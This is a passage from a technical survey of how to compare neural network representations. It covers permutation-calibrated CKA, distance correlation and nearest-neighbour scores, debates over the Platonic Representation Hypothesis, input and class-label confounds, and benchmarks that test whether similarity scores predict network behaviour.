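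Adjacent layers in a real network resemble each other, so their scores are not independent and the inflation is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on the inflation that does not require independence. If individual chance scores vary around their mean with a spread of at most σ, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M).

This term is small for many scores. For ten-nearest-neighbour overlap with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation by chance is about 0.001 if the inputs' overlaps are roughly independent, so comparing 1,000 pairs instead of one would raise the expected maximum from 0.010 to only about 0.013. For ordinary CKA, differences in chance level between pairs may matter more. These arise because layers have different effective dimensions, and a search for the highest score tends to find pairs whose chance level is high.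 Debiasing removes those differences, but the maximum of many debiased scores is still above zero on average.

Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial networks to isolate the effect of depth. Every layer was an independent random table with eight times as many units as inputs. The highest CKA across pairs of layers rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair's score separately and then taking the maximum did not prevent this rise.

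### Calibration by shuffling

Their solution is to shuffle the pairing and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. The scores obtained this way form a permutation null, which shows what chance alone produces. The procedure works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs, and use this one new order for every layer of the second network. Recompute all the scores and record the highest.
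3. Repeat step 2 with a new shuffle each time. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 shuffles.
4. Sort s together with all the shuffled maxima. At a 5% significance level, the threshold t is the value 95% of the way up the list. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th lowest of the 501 values.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, $\max\big(0,\ (s-t)/(1-t)\big)$.

A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. The p-value is the fraction of the 501 values, including s itself, that are at least as high as s, so it cannot be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

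The layers have to share a shuffle because shuffling each one separately would destroy the relations between them and make the chance scores more independent than they are in the real search. The highest chance score would then usually be too high, and so would the threshold. For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, the same steps apply without the search.

For simple Gaussian data, calibration recovers nearly the right value. Two 4,096-unit layers with a true CKA of 0.25 score about 0.85 with 1,024 inputs. Chance scores for such wide layers hardly vary, so the threshold is close to 0.80, and calibration gives (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. Gröger and colleagues likewise found that calibrated and debiased CKA closely agreed in a test on artificial data. Calibration also works for scores that have no debiased version.

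With too few inputs, even a perfect score can fail to reach statistical significance. Toy networks A and B have a linear CKA of 1, but four of the 24 possible orders of B's rows give that score, so the p-value is 4/24, or 0.17. The CKA of 0.47 between A and D is slightly below the average of 0.49 over all 24 orders of D's rows. The 0.47 correctly describes the four pictures, but it is no evidence that the two networks would treat other pictures similarly.

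Shuffling doesn't change some scores, such as the KL divergence between separately fitted Gaussians or a mutual information of log n, so these scores can never pass the test.

The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the networks are unrelated. Frames from the same video violate this assumption because they resemble one another in almost any network. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as those only within groups. Shuffling within classes can similarly test whether the similarity between two networks goes beyond class labels.

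### Do larger models converge on the same representation?

The best-known claim affected by this question comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure behind them.

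Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested its hypothesis across pictures and text with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model received each picture and a language model its caption, so row i of both tables of representations came from the same picture-caption pair. The paper measured mutual 10-nearest neighbours for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Scores were higher for better language models, better vision models and more detailed captions.

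The highest score in Huh and colleagues' main comparison was only 0.16. They ask whether this shows weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise, and leave the question open. At that score, two representations share on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. The agreement is therefore real, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs. Ordinary CKA rose with the language model's capability, as they expected from chance alone. For independent Gaussian activations, replacing a 1,024-unit language model with an 8,192-unit one would raise its CKA with a 768-unit vision model from 0.46 to 0.62. They therefore measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration:

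| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual 10-nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual 100-nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two representations after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. A score based on it fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a subset of 48 pairs. In another experiment, with video models, neighbour overlap again rose with capability, but calibrated CKA did not.

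Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent convergence in global scores such as CKA came from the networks' width and depth. They propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which inputs are close to each other. The Platonic hypothesis implies this claim, since networks with the same geometry also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

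This is good evidence that the raw CKA trend was misleading, but less clear evidence against global convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. Debiased CKA and calibration correct for the same width bias, yet debiased CKA lost its trend completely, so the size of the remaining trend depends on the details of the correction. The value of 0.65 before calibration also suggests that debiasing is not enough if a researcher still picks the best layers. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is about whether that similarity grows with capability.

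The result barely weakens the original evidence, which was based on neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They dropped it because CKA gives the similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, as much weight as that of related ones. Their weak trend is compatible with the raw correlation of 0.86, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply.

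### Shared neighbours or shared distances?

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether nearby inputs are equally far apart in both networks. They calculated CKA with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1, which gives weight only to very small distances. The raw scores were close to 1, but calibration reduced them to nearly zero. They took this to mean that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the exact distances between them.

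The test is probably too strict to show this. The experiment follows Huh and colleagues' protocol, which scales every row to length 1. With a bandwidth of 0.1, two inputs at a distance of 1 then have a similarity of about 10⁻²². Unless many inputs are nearly identical, each input is similar only to itself, and every network has almost the same similarity matrix. With bandwidths of 0.5 or more, the calibrated scores did show agreement, but it levelled off as models grew.

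The September 2026 reply *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) argues that the comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain the contrast between the two scores.

To separate them, they introduce a global score that also ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. By chance, this share would be 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. After calibration, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across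 the pairs.

They then required distances to agree as well. For each link or neighbour relation that the two networks share, they compare its lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, after dividing each network's distances by their 90th percentile. The relation counts with a weight of

$$w=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\log \ell_1-\log \ell_2|}{\tau}\Big).$$

The tolerance τ determines how closely the lengths have to match. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01. A smaller τ must lower the scores, and they fell from about 85% of the unweighted value at τ = 1 to under 6% at τ = 0.01. More informative is whether larger models still agree better than smaller ones. The next table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within model families:

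| Requirement | Language model size, neighbours | Language model size, tree | Vision model size, neighbours | Vision model size, tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same relations only | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| τ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

All four correlations fell significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but converge much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern when they used cosine similarities or distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and when they compared 143 pairs of video and language models.

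The local half of this conclusion is well supported, but the spanning tree is weaker evidence of global agreement than its name suggests. The tree always includes the shortest link from each input, so at least half of its links join an input to its nearest neighbour. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may be short, and use "global" to mean that the links together connect the whole set. But if most of the agreement is on nearest-neighbour links, the tree score largely repeats the neighbour score, which would help explain the correlation of 0.968. Comparing only the longest links in each tree would be a better test of global agreement.

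The evidence about distances also depends on how closely they are required to match. At τ = 0.1, the trend with vision model size was almost as strong as with no distance requirement, at least for neighbours, but the trend with language model size was less than half as strong. At τ = 0.01, even a 1% difference in length reduces a relation's weight to 0.37. Two training runs of the same model might not meet that standard, so comparing such runs would show how much distance agreement is reasonable to expect.

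### What to expect from distance correlation

Neither Gröger and colleagues nor You and colleagues test distance correlation, so their results only suggest how it would behave on these models. The uncorrected version would almost certainly be misleading. Even if the activations were independent and Gaussian, its squared value between a language model and a 768-unit vision model would rise from 0.77 to 0.85 as the language model's width increased from 1,024 to 8,192 units.

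Bias-corrected distance correlation would probably behave like debiased CKA, whose trend disappeared after calibration, because the two nearly agree in wide layers where many directions have similar variance. Distance correlation also uses every pair of inputs. Among 1,024 inputs there are about 524,000 pairs, and at most 10,240 (2%) pair an input with one of its ten nearest neighbours. If networks converge only in which inputs are neighbours, distance correlation may barely reflect this.

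Distance correlation may give somewhat different results, however, because it gives less weight than linear CKA to the directions of largest variance and can detect nonlinear relations. If larger models increasingly agree on directions of smaller variance, a trend that disappears with CKA might remain with distance correlation.

A direct test would take little computation. A researcher could compute the bias-corrected score for all pairs of layers in the same 204 pairs of models, take the maximum, and calibrate it with shared shuffles. Each layer's centred distance matrix needs computing only once, because a shuffle only reorders its rows and columns. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of linear CKA, which can reuse its matrices in the same way, took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

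## When does a high score reflect only the inputs or the class labels?

Shuffling the inputs tests whether two representations are related at all. Two networks that receive the same inputs nearly always have related representations, even if neither has learned anything, because a layer with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar activations. A calibrated score well above chance may therefore reflect only the inputs.

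In an extreme example from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained image network, ResNet-18. Given the same 20 small photographs, the two networks had a CKA of 0.99 between their first layers. The original network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although they should share low-level features such as edge detectors. Chance similarity probably inflates both scores, since 20 inputs are very few for a wide layer.

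### Removing the similarity of the inputs

To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a similarity matrix K⁰ from the raw pixels. From each network's matrix K they subtract the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K,K^0\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}.$$

They then compare the remainders. CKA also requires removing the negative eigenvalues of K′, because subtraction can leave a matrix that no kernel could produce. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

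Partial distance correlation applies the same idea to distances. Let Ã, B̃ and C̃ be the U-centred distance matrices of the two networks and the inputs, and let (Ã·B̃) be the bias-corrected estimate of squared distance covariance. Székely and Rizzo project the input distances out of each network's matrix:

$$P(\tilde A)=\tilde A-\frac{(\tilde A\cdot\tilde C)}{(\tilde C\cdot\tilde C)}\,\tilde C .$$

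The score is the cosine of the angle between P(Ã) and P(B̃). With ordinary centring, the remainder would typically not be the centred distance matrix of any set of points, so it would be hard to interpret. Székely and Rizzo prove that with U-centring it always is, for some n points in at most n − 2 dimensions. There is also a shortcut that needs only the three bias-corrected distance correlations:

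$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{1-r_{XZ}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{YZ}^2}} .$$

Suppose two networks have one unit each, and each unit's activation is the picture's brightness plus independent noise. Brightness and noise are Gaussian with equal variance. The networks share only brightness. The squared distance correlation is 0.206 between the two units and 0.432 between each unit and brightness. The partial score, which controls for brightness, is (0.206 − 0.432²)/(1 − 0.432²), or 0.024.

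The control removes most, but not all, of the similarity here. Székely and Rizzo use this example to show that the partial score can be positive even when two variables are independent once the third is known. They also give an opposite example, in which the score is zero but some dependence remains.

With enough data, a significance test will detect the small remainder. Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, simulated independent pairs of variables and added the same third variable to both. After controlling for the third variable, a test at the 5% level should find a relation in about 5% of trials. For one pair of distributions, the partial distance correlation test found one in 20% of trials with 50 samples and in 57% with 10,000. Ordinary partial correlation stayed near 5% because the third variable's effect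 was linear. When the effect was nonlinear, both tests found false relations too often, in one case in 81% of trials for partial distance correlation and 51% for ordinary partial correlation. A significant partial distance correlation is therefore weak evidence that two networks share more than their inputs, and its size is more informative than its p-value.

The size of the partial score can be unstable in early layers, which follow the inputs closely. If two networks each score 0.99 with the inputs and 0.99 with each other, their partial score is 0.50, but it drops to 0.25 if they score 0.985 with each other.

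### How well the correction works

Cui and colleagues tested whether the correction helps to tell trained networks from random ones. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with 50 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10. They also made 50 random networks, either by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by permuting them within each layer. A trained pair counted as detected if it scored higher than the upper 95% limit for random pairs. The table gives the share of the 50 trained pairs detected at each depth:

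| Block of layers | CKA, against noisy weights | Corrected CKA, against noisy weights | CKA, against permuted weights | Corrected CKA, against permuted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

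The correction clearly helps in blocks 3 and 4 but hardly at all in deeper ones. In the last blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks really differ there, because they learned different classes. Another possible reason is that subtracting a multiple of the input matrix cannot undo the effect of many nonlinear layers.

Subtracting the previous layer's similarity matrix instead of the input's raised detection in block 5 from 4% to 78% against permuted weights, but lowered detection in block 4 from 100% to 42% against noisy weights. This subtraction also removes whatever the earlier layers contributed, so a layer that only passes on a useful representation would have almost nothing left to compare.

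The correction made a larger difference when the inputs varied between comparisons. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and compared each copy with the original. They expected less similarity for languages further from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and representational similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. Four languages provide only limited evidence, and the improvement was smaller in a similar test on four image styles, from 0.80 to 0.90.

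### What the correction can wrongly remove

Controlling for the inputs can remove real agreement. If two networks reproduce the input distances exactly, their representations have the same shape, but nothing remains after the projection, and Székely and Rizzo define the partial score as zero. In a less extreme case, two networks that learn to tell day from night may both arrange pictures by brightness because the task requires it. Brightness also strongly affects pixel distances, so the correction would remove much of what they learned.

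The correction can also miss similarity that comes only from the inputs. It removes a single pattern of distances, and pixel distances poorly reflect many simple properties of a picture, such as whether its main object is on the left. Two networks that respond to such a property would still score high. For language models, a researcher could repeat the correction with several input measures, such as text length, shared words and the final characters, to see which accounts for the similarity.

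No version of this control can condition on the whole input, because the exact input to two deterministic networks fixes both activations and leaves no variation to compare. Conditional distance correlation instead measures dependence among inputs with similar values of the control variable. Calculating it directly requires a table with n³ entries, or a billion for 1,000 inputs. *DISCO* (2025) gives an exact method that needs memory proportional to n², and uses it to train networks not to rely on misleading shortcuts. If we used this method to compare networks, the result would still depend on how close two inputs' values must be to count as similar.

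### Removing one network from another

In *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, Zhen, Meng and colleagues (2022) control for a second network to find what the first represents that the second does not. They took the layer before the classifier in several networks trained on ImageNet and compared it with embeddings of the class names from BERT, a language model. In these embeddings, related names such as "cat" and "dog" should be closer than unrelated ones. The team then repeated the comparison after projecting out a second network. In the table below, ViT is a Transformer for images, and the others are convolutional networks, an older design.

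| Network X | Network Y | X with class names | Y with class names | X after removing Y | Y after removing X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ViT | VGG-19 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| ViT | DenseNet-121 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

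Removing ResNet-18 leaves most of ViT's relation to the class names intact, while removing ViT eliminates most of ResNet-18's. Solving the shortcut formula for the score between ViT and ResNet-18 gives about 0.45, so the two overlap substantially.

The last row casts doubt on Zhen and colleagues' interpretation of a higher score as more information about the classes. ResNet-152 classifies 82.5% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 79.0%, yet removing ResNet-50 leaves almost nothing of ResNet-152's score. The scores measure how closely the distances between pictures follow BERT's distances between class names, not how well a classifier can read the class. All the scores are below 0.05, so none of the networks follows BERT's distances closely.

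This control does not address similarity that comes from the pictures themselves. When Zhen and colleagues compared layers of ViT and the ResNets directly with distance correlation, the first sixth of the layers were highly similar and the last few were the least similar. Networks that share only their inputs would probably show the same pattern, since early layers stay closest to the pixels.

### Agreement on classes alone

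Two classifiers trained on the same labels learn to separate the same classes. If both place the classes far apart, this shared grouping can determine most of the score, even when the networks arrange the pictures within each class in unrelated ways.

Suppose two layers from different networks each have 512 units and place ten equally common classes at equally spaced centres. Half of each layer's variance lies between the classes. The other half lies within them, is spread evenly over all 512 units and is unrelated between the networks. With unlimited inputs, their linear CKA is 0.95, because CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions and the between-class variance is concentrated in nine directions. If only a tenth of the variance lay between classes, CKA would still be 0.36.

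A test using ordinary shuffles would find both scores highly significant, because those shuffles destroy the class structure along with everything else. A researcher can instead reorder one network's rows only within each class, a restricted shuffle of the kind Gröger and colleagues recommend for grouped inputs. In this example, the within-class shuffles would leave CKA at about 0.95, the same as the original score, which shows that the networks share only the class structure.

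Partial distance correlation with the class labels as the control is a weaker test than shuffling within classes. Labels are usually coded so that all classes are equally far apart, so the projection removes only an equally spaced arrangement. If cats are nearer to dogs than to trucks in both networks' representations, that agreement remains after the projection. Within-class shuffling leaves the class centres in place, so agreement about which classes are close together also counts as class structure. Running both tests can therefore separate agreement about relations between classes from agreement about individual pictures.

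Another option is to compute the score separately for each class. Kornblith and colleagues did this for ten-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over the ten classes. The within-class CKA was similar to CKA over all the images, which suggests that class labels were not the main source of similarity in those networks. Such comparisons need bias-corrected scores, because each class has fewer inputs and this raises the chance level of ordinary CKA. For two unrelated layers of 512 units with equal variances, that level is 0.05 with 10,000 inputs but 0.34 with the 1,000 inputs of a single class.

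### A few dominant units or inputs

A single unit with very large activations can determine nearly all the distances in a layer. Suppose two networks each have a layer of 1,000 units. One unit has a standard deviation of 100 and is identical in both networks, while the other 999 have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. Linear CKA is then above 0.9999 and distance correlation is almost 1, although only one of the 1,000 units matches. Without that unit, both scores would be zero in a large enough sample. Rescaling every unit to the same variance would lower CKA to 0.001.

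Very deep or wide networks often have a dominant direction in their representations. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studies long runs of consecutive layers that have very high CKA with one another. These runs appear when a network is large relative to its training set. In those layers, the first principal component accounts for a large share of the variance. The high CKA reflects the alignment of these components across layers, so it does not show that the layers agree in their other directions.

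A few unusual inputs can have the same effect. In many language models, the marker that opens a text has much larger activations than ordinary tokens. Suppose each row is one token, 1% of the rows are opening markers, and each network's layer has 1,000 units. Both networks shift the markers by 100 along one unit, and apart from this shift, all activations are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. Two tokens are usually about 45 apart, so the shift is only a little more than twice that distance. Linear CKA would still be about 0.89 and the squared distance correlation about 0.77, but both would fall to zero if the markers were dropped.

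The simplest check is again to recompute the score without the suspect units or rows. Removing each layer's first principal component, instead of single units, keeps the score invariant to rotation. If the score drops sharply, the similarity may still matter, because a dominant direction can affect the output. It is then accurate to say that the networks are aligned along that direction, and the recomputed score measures how well they are aligned in the rest.

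### Scores that training has targeted

A score is harder to interpret when a network has been trained to raise or lower it. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe cite work by Davari and colleagues in which targeted changes raised or lowered CKA at will without altering the network's behavior. One such change moves the representations of some inputs far in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Making this change in only one of two identical networks can bring the CKA between them close to zero.

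Training on a score can also change behaviour. Zhen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the distance correlation between its features and those of an existing network of the same design. Its accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained without the penalty. They then tested both on pictures altered to fool the existing network. Under one strong attack, the network trained with the penalty classified 59% of these pictures correctly, and the other classified 49%. This is good evidence that the penalty made the features differ in a way that affected behaviour, because the attack is a separate test from the score.

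Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe also describe a network that became more robust to such attacks and behaved more like humans after it was trained to raise its CKA with recordings from macaque visual cortex. They note that researchers doing this kind of study do not specify whether they used debiased CKA. This matters because spreading a network's variance more evenly over its units raises the chance level of ordinary CKA, so training can raise the score without making the network more like its target. A fair test of a network trained on one score would use debiased scores, new inputs and at least one measure of a different kind.

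Training can also collapse a representation, so that all inputs map to nearly the same point. Shrinking a network's activations by a factor of a million doesn't change its CKA or distance correlation with other networks, although a little noise would then erase the differences between inputs. Reporting the spread of the activations alongside the score would reveal the collapse.

Suppose two networks each map all inputs except one to a single point, and the exception is the same input in both. Their distances then match up to a scale factor, so ordinary distance correlation and linear CKA are both 1. The bias-corrected distance correlation is 0, because U-centring sets every entry of each distance matrix to zero, as Székely and Rizzo show for any sample of n points in which at least n − 1 coincide. The correction does not protect against two outliers, because the bias-corrected score is also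 1 if both networks map the same two inputs to one distant point and all the others to a single point.

### Neighbours that change with depth

The pattern of scores across layers can provide evidence that a single score cannot. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open-weight language models from five developers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fed each model the same 2,048 web texts, recorded the last token's activations after every layer, and computed mutual 10-nearest neighbours for every pair of layers.

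In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) shared seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the two layers may simply have responded to that phrase. But Llama's layer 30 shared none of its ten neighbours with Llama's layer 10, and six with Gemma's layer 40.

The same pattern appeared throughout the set, with neighbours differing between early and late layers of one model but matching at corresponding depths of different models, such as 30% of the way through each. To test this, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score of layer pairs at corresponding depths with that of all other pairs. They cut each table of scores into blocks of five by five layers and reassembled the blocks at random 100,000 times, to scramble depth while preserving the resemblance between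 adjacent layers. The difference was significant for every pair of models, and the largest p-value was 0.005.

Input similarity alone cannot explain why depth matters. If every layer merely preserved the same similarities among the texts, each text would have the same neighbours in every layer. If the layers gradually lost those similarities, two models would agree less in their late layers than in their early ones, but Wolfram and Schein found about as much agreement between late or middle layers as between early ones.

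Representations from different models can agree because of a superficial feature of the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 strings of 100 random characters, early and late layers of different models still shared many neighbours, mostly strings with the same last few characters. But the agreement no longer followed depth, and the middle layers of different models had little in common.

The models could still be responding to simple features of the texts, with different features dominating at different depths. The features would then come from the inputs, but something about the models or their training would have to explain why the models use them in the same order. One possible explanation is overlapping training data, since language models learn from much of the same web text. Wolfram and Schein also gave one model passages from English books and another the German translations,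 which removes most of the overlap in wording. The similarity was lower, and the depth pattern was weak but still present, most clearly in the middle layers.

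## Do similarity scores predict how networks behave?

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers test a similarity score by checking whether it reflects differences between networks that they can observe or have created. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) calls these approaches grounding by prediction and grounding by design. In grounding by prediction, researchers compare networks whose outputs or accuracy differ, and a good measure gives higher scores to pairs that behave more alike. In grounding by design, they train groups of networks in deliberately different ways, and a good measure gives higher scores to pairs from the same group than to pairs from different groups.

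Even a perfect measure would not get a perfect score under either approach. Networks with the same outputs can have different representations, and a measure that correctly detected the difference would score lower for it. Training networks differently may also fail to change their representations as the researchers intended.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Tests of whether similarity scores predict how networks behave go back to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). These tests require a measure to be sensitive, meaning its score responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning its score does not respond to other changes.

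To check specificity, they compared BERT language models trained from different random seeds. Under projection-weighted canonical correlation, a version of mean canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of a layer's activity, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the second model's layer 7 closer to the first model's layer 7 than layers 4 and 10 of the first model were.

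To test the similarity score's sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the score showed a larger difference from the original layer than it shows between networks trained from two random seeds. As they deleted components, they measured how accurately a linear probe classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

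| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts late because a component with 1% of the largest component's variance gets only one ten-thousandth of its weight. Distance correlation weights components more evenly, so it would probably react sooner, but Ding and colleagues did not test it.

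They then turned these checks into a general procedure. A researcher collects a set of networks or layers, measures some ability of each, and takes the best one as a reference. The researcher then compares each of the others with the reference, computing the difference in ability and the distance given by the similarity measure. The result is the rank correlation between the differences and the distances.

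None of the three measures, CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation, was the best predictor in every test. When the representations varied in layer depth, CKA had the highest correlations with probe accuracy, 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks. When they varied in the number of deleted components, CKA had the lowest correlation, 0.75 against 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two. Another test used 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Distances computed from ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted canonical correlation. Some of the variation between seeds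 therefore reflects differences in behavior, which a measure that ignored all of that variation would miss.

The hardest task used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The task measured each model's accuracy on difficult questions about antonyms and about numbers. No similarity measure had a correlation above 0.24 for antonyms or 0.12 for numbers.

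### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi applies the same idea on a larger scale. It tests 24 similarity measures, including distance correlation and CKA, on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It has six tests:

- **Accuracy.** Researchers train ten networks of the same design from different seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They correlate each pair's similarity score with the difference in accuracy.
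- **Outputs.** They use the same 45 pairs, but measure how far the two networks' predictions differ on each input. The main yardstick is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between output probabilities.
- **Random labels.** Some groups of networks learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones, which they can only memorise.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain a clue to the label, and the groups differ in how reliable the clue is. For images, it is a small dot whose colour matches the class.
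- **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how much the researchers distort the training data, for example by adding noise to pictures.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers that are further apart should get lower scores.

All tests except the last use the final hidden layer. In the three tests with groups, each group has five networks, and the result is the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With three groups, random scores would give an area of about 0.3, because 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group.

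Klabunde and colleagues give detailed results for one architecture of each kind: the graph network GraphSAGE, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet-18 on photographs. The last row of the following table shows rank correlations between the similarity of layers and their closeness.

| Test | GraphSAGE: CKA | GraphSAGE: distance correlation | BERT: CKA | BERT: distance correlation | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: distance correlation |
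| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Layer order | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation and CKA both separate the image networks well but barely detect which shortcuts BERT learned. Distance correlation is better at putting layers in order. The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice between the two measures. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *ReSi* (2024), gives full results for graph networks. On a large network of computer science papers, distance correlation separated the random-label groups perfectly for all three architectures. On a smaller citation network, distance correlation scored between 0.25 and 0.44 and CKA between 0.24 and 0.43, not far from guessing.

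### Accuracy and outputs

The next table shows how well the two measures track differences in accuracy and outputs. The first three rows are language models that classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, and SmolLM2 is a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters. The other rows are image networks on ImageNet100, which has photographs in 100 classes. A positive number means pairs with more similar representations tend to behave more alike.

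| Network | Accuracy: CKA | Accuracy: distance correlation | Outputs: CKA | Outputs: distance correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| VGG-11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
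| VGG-19 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

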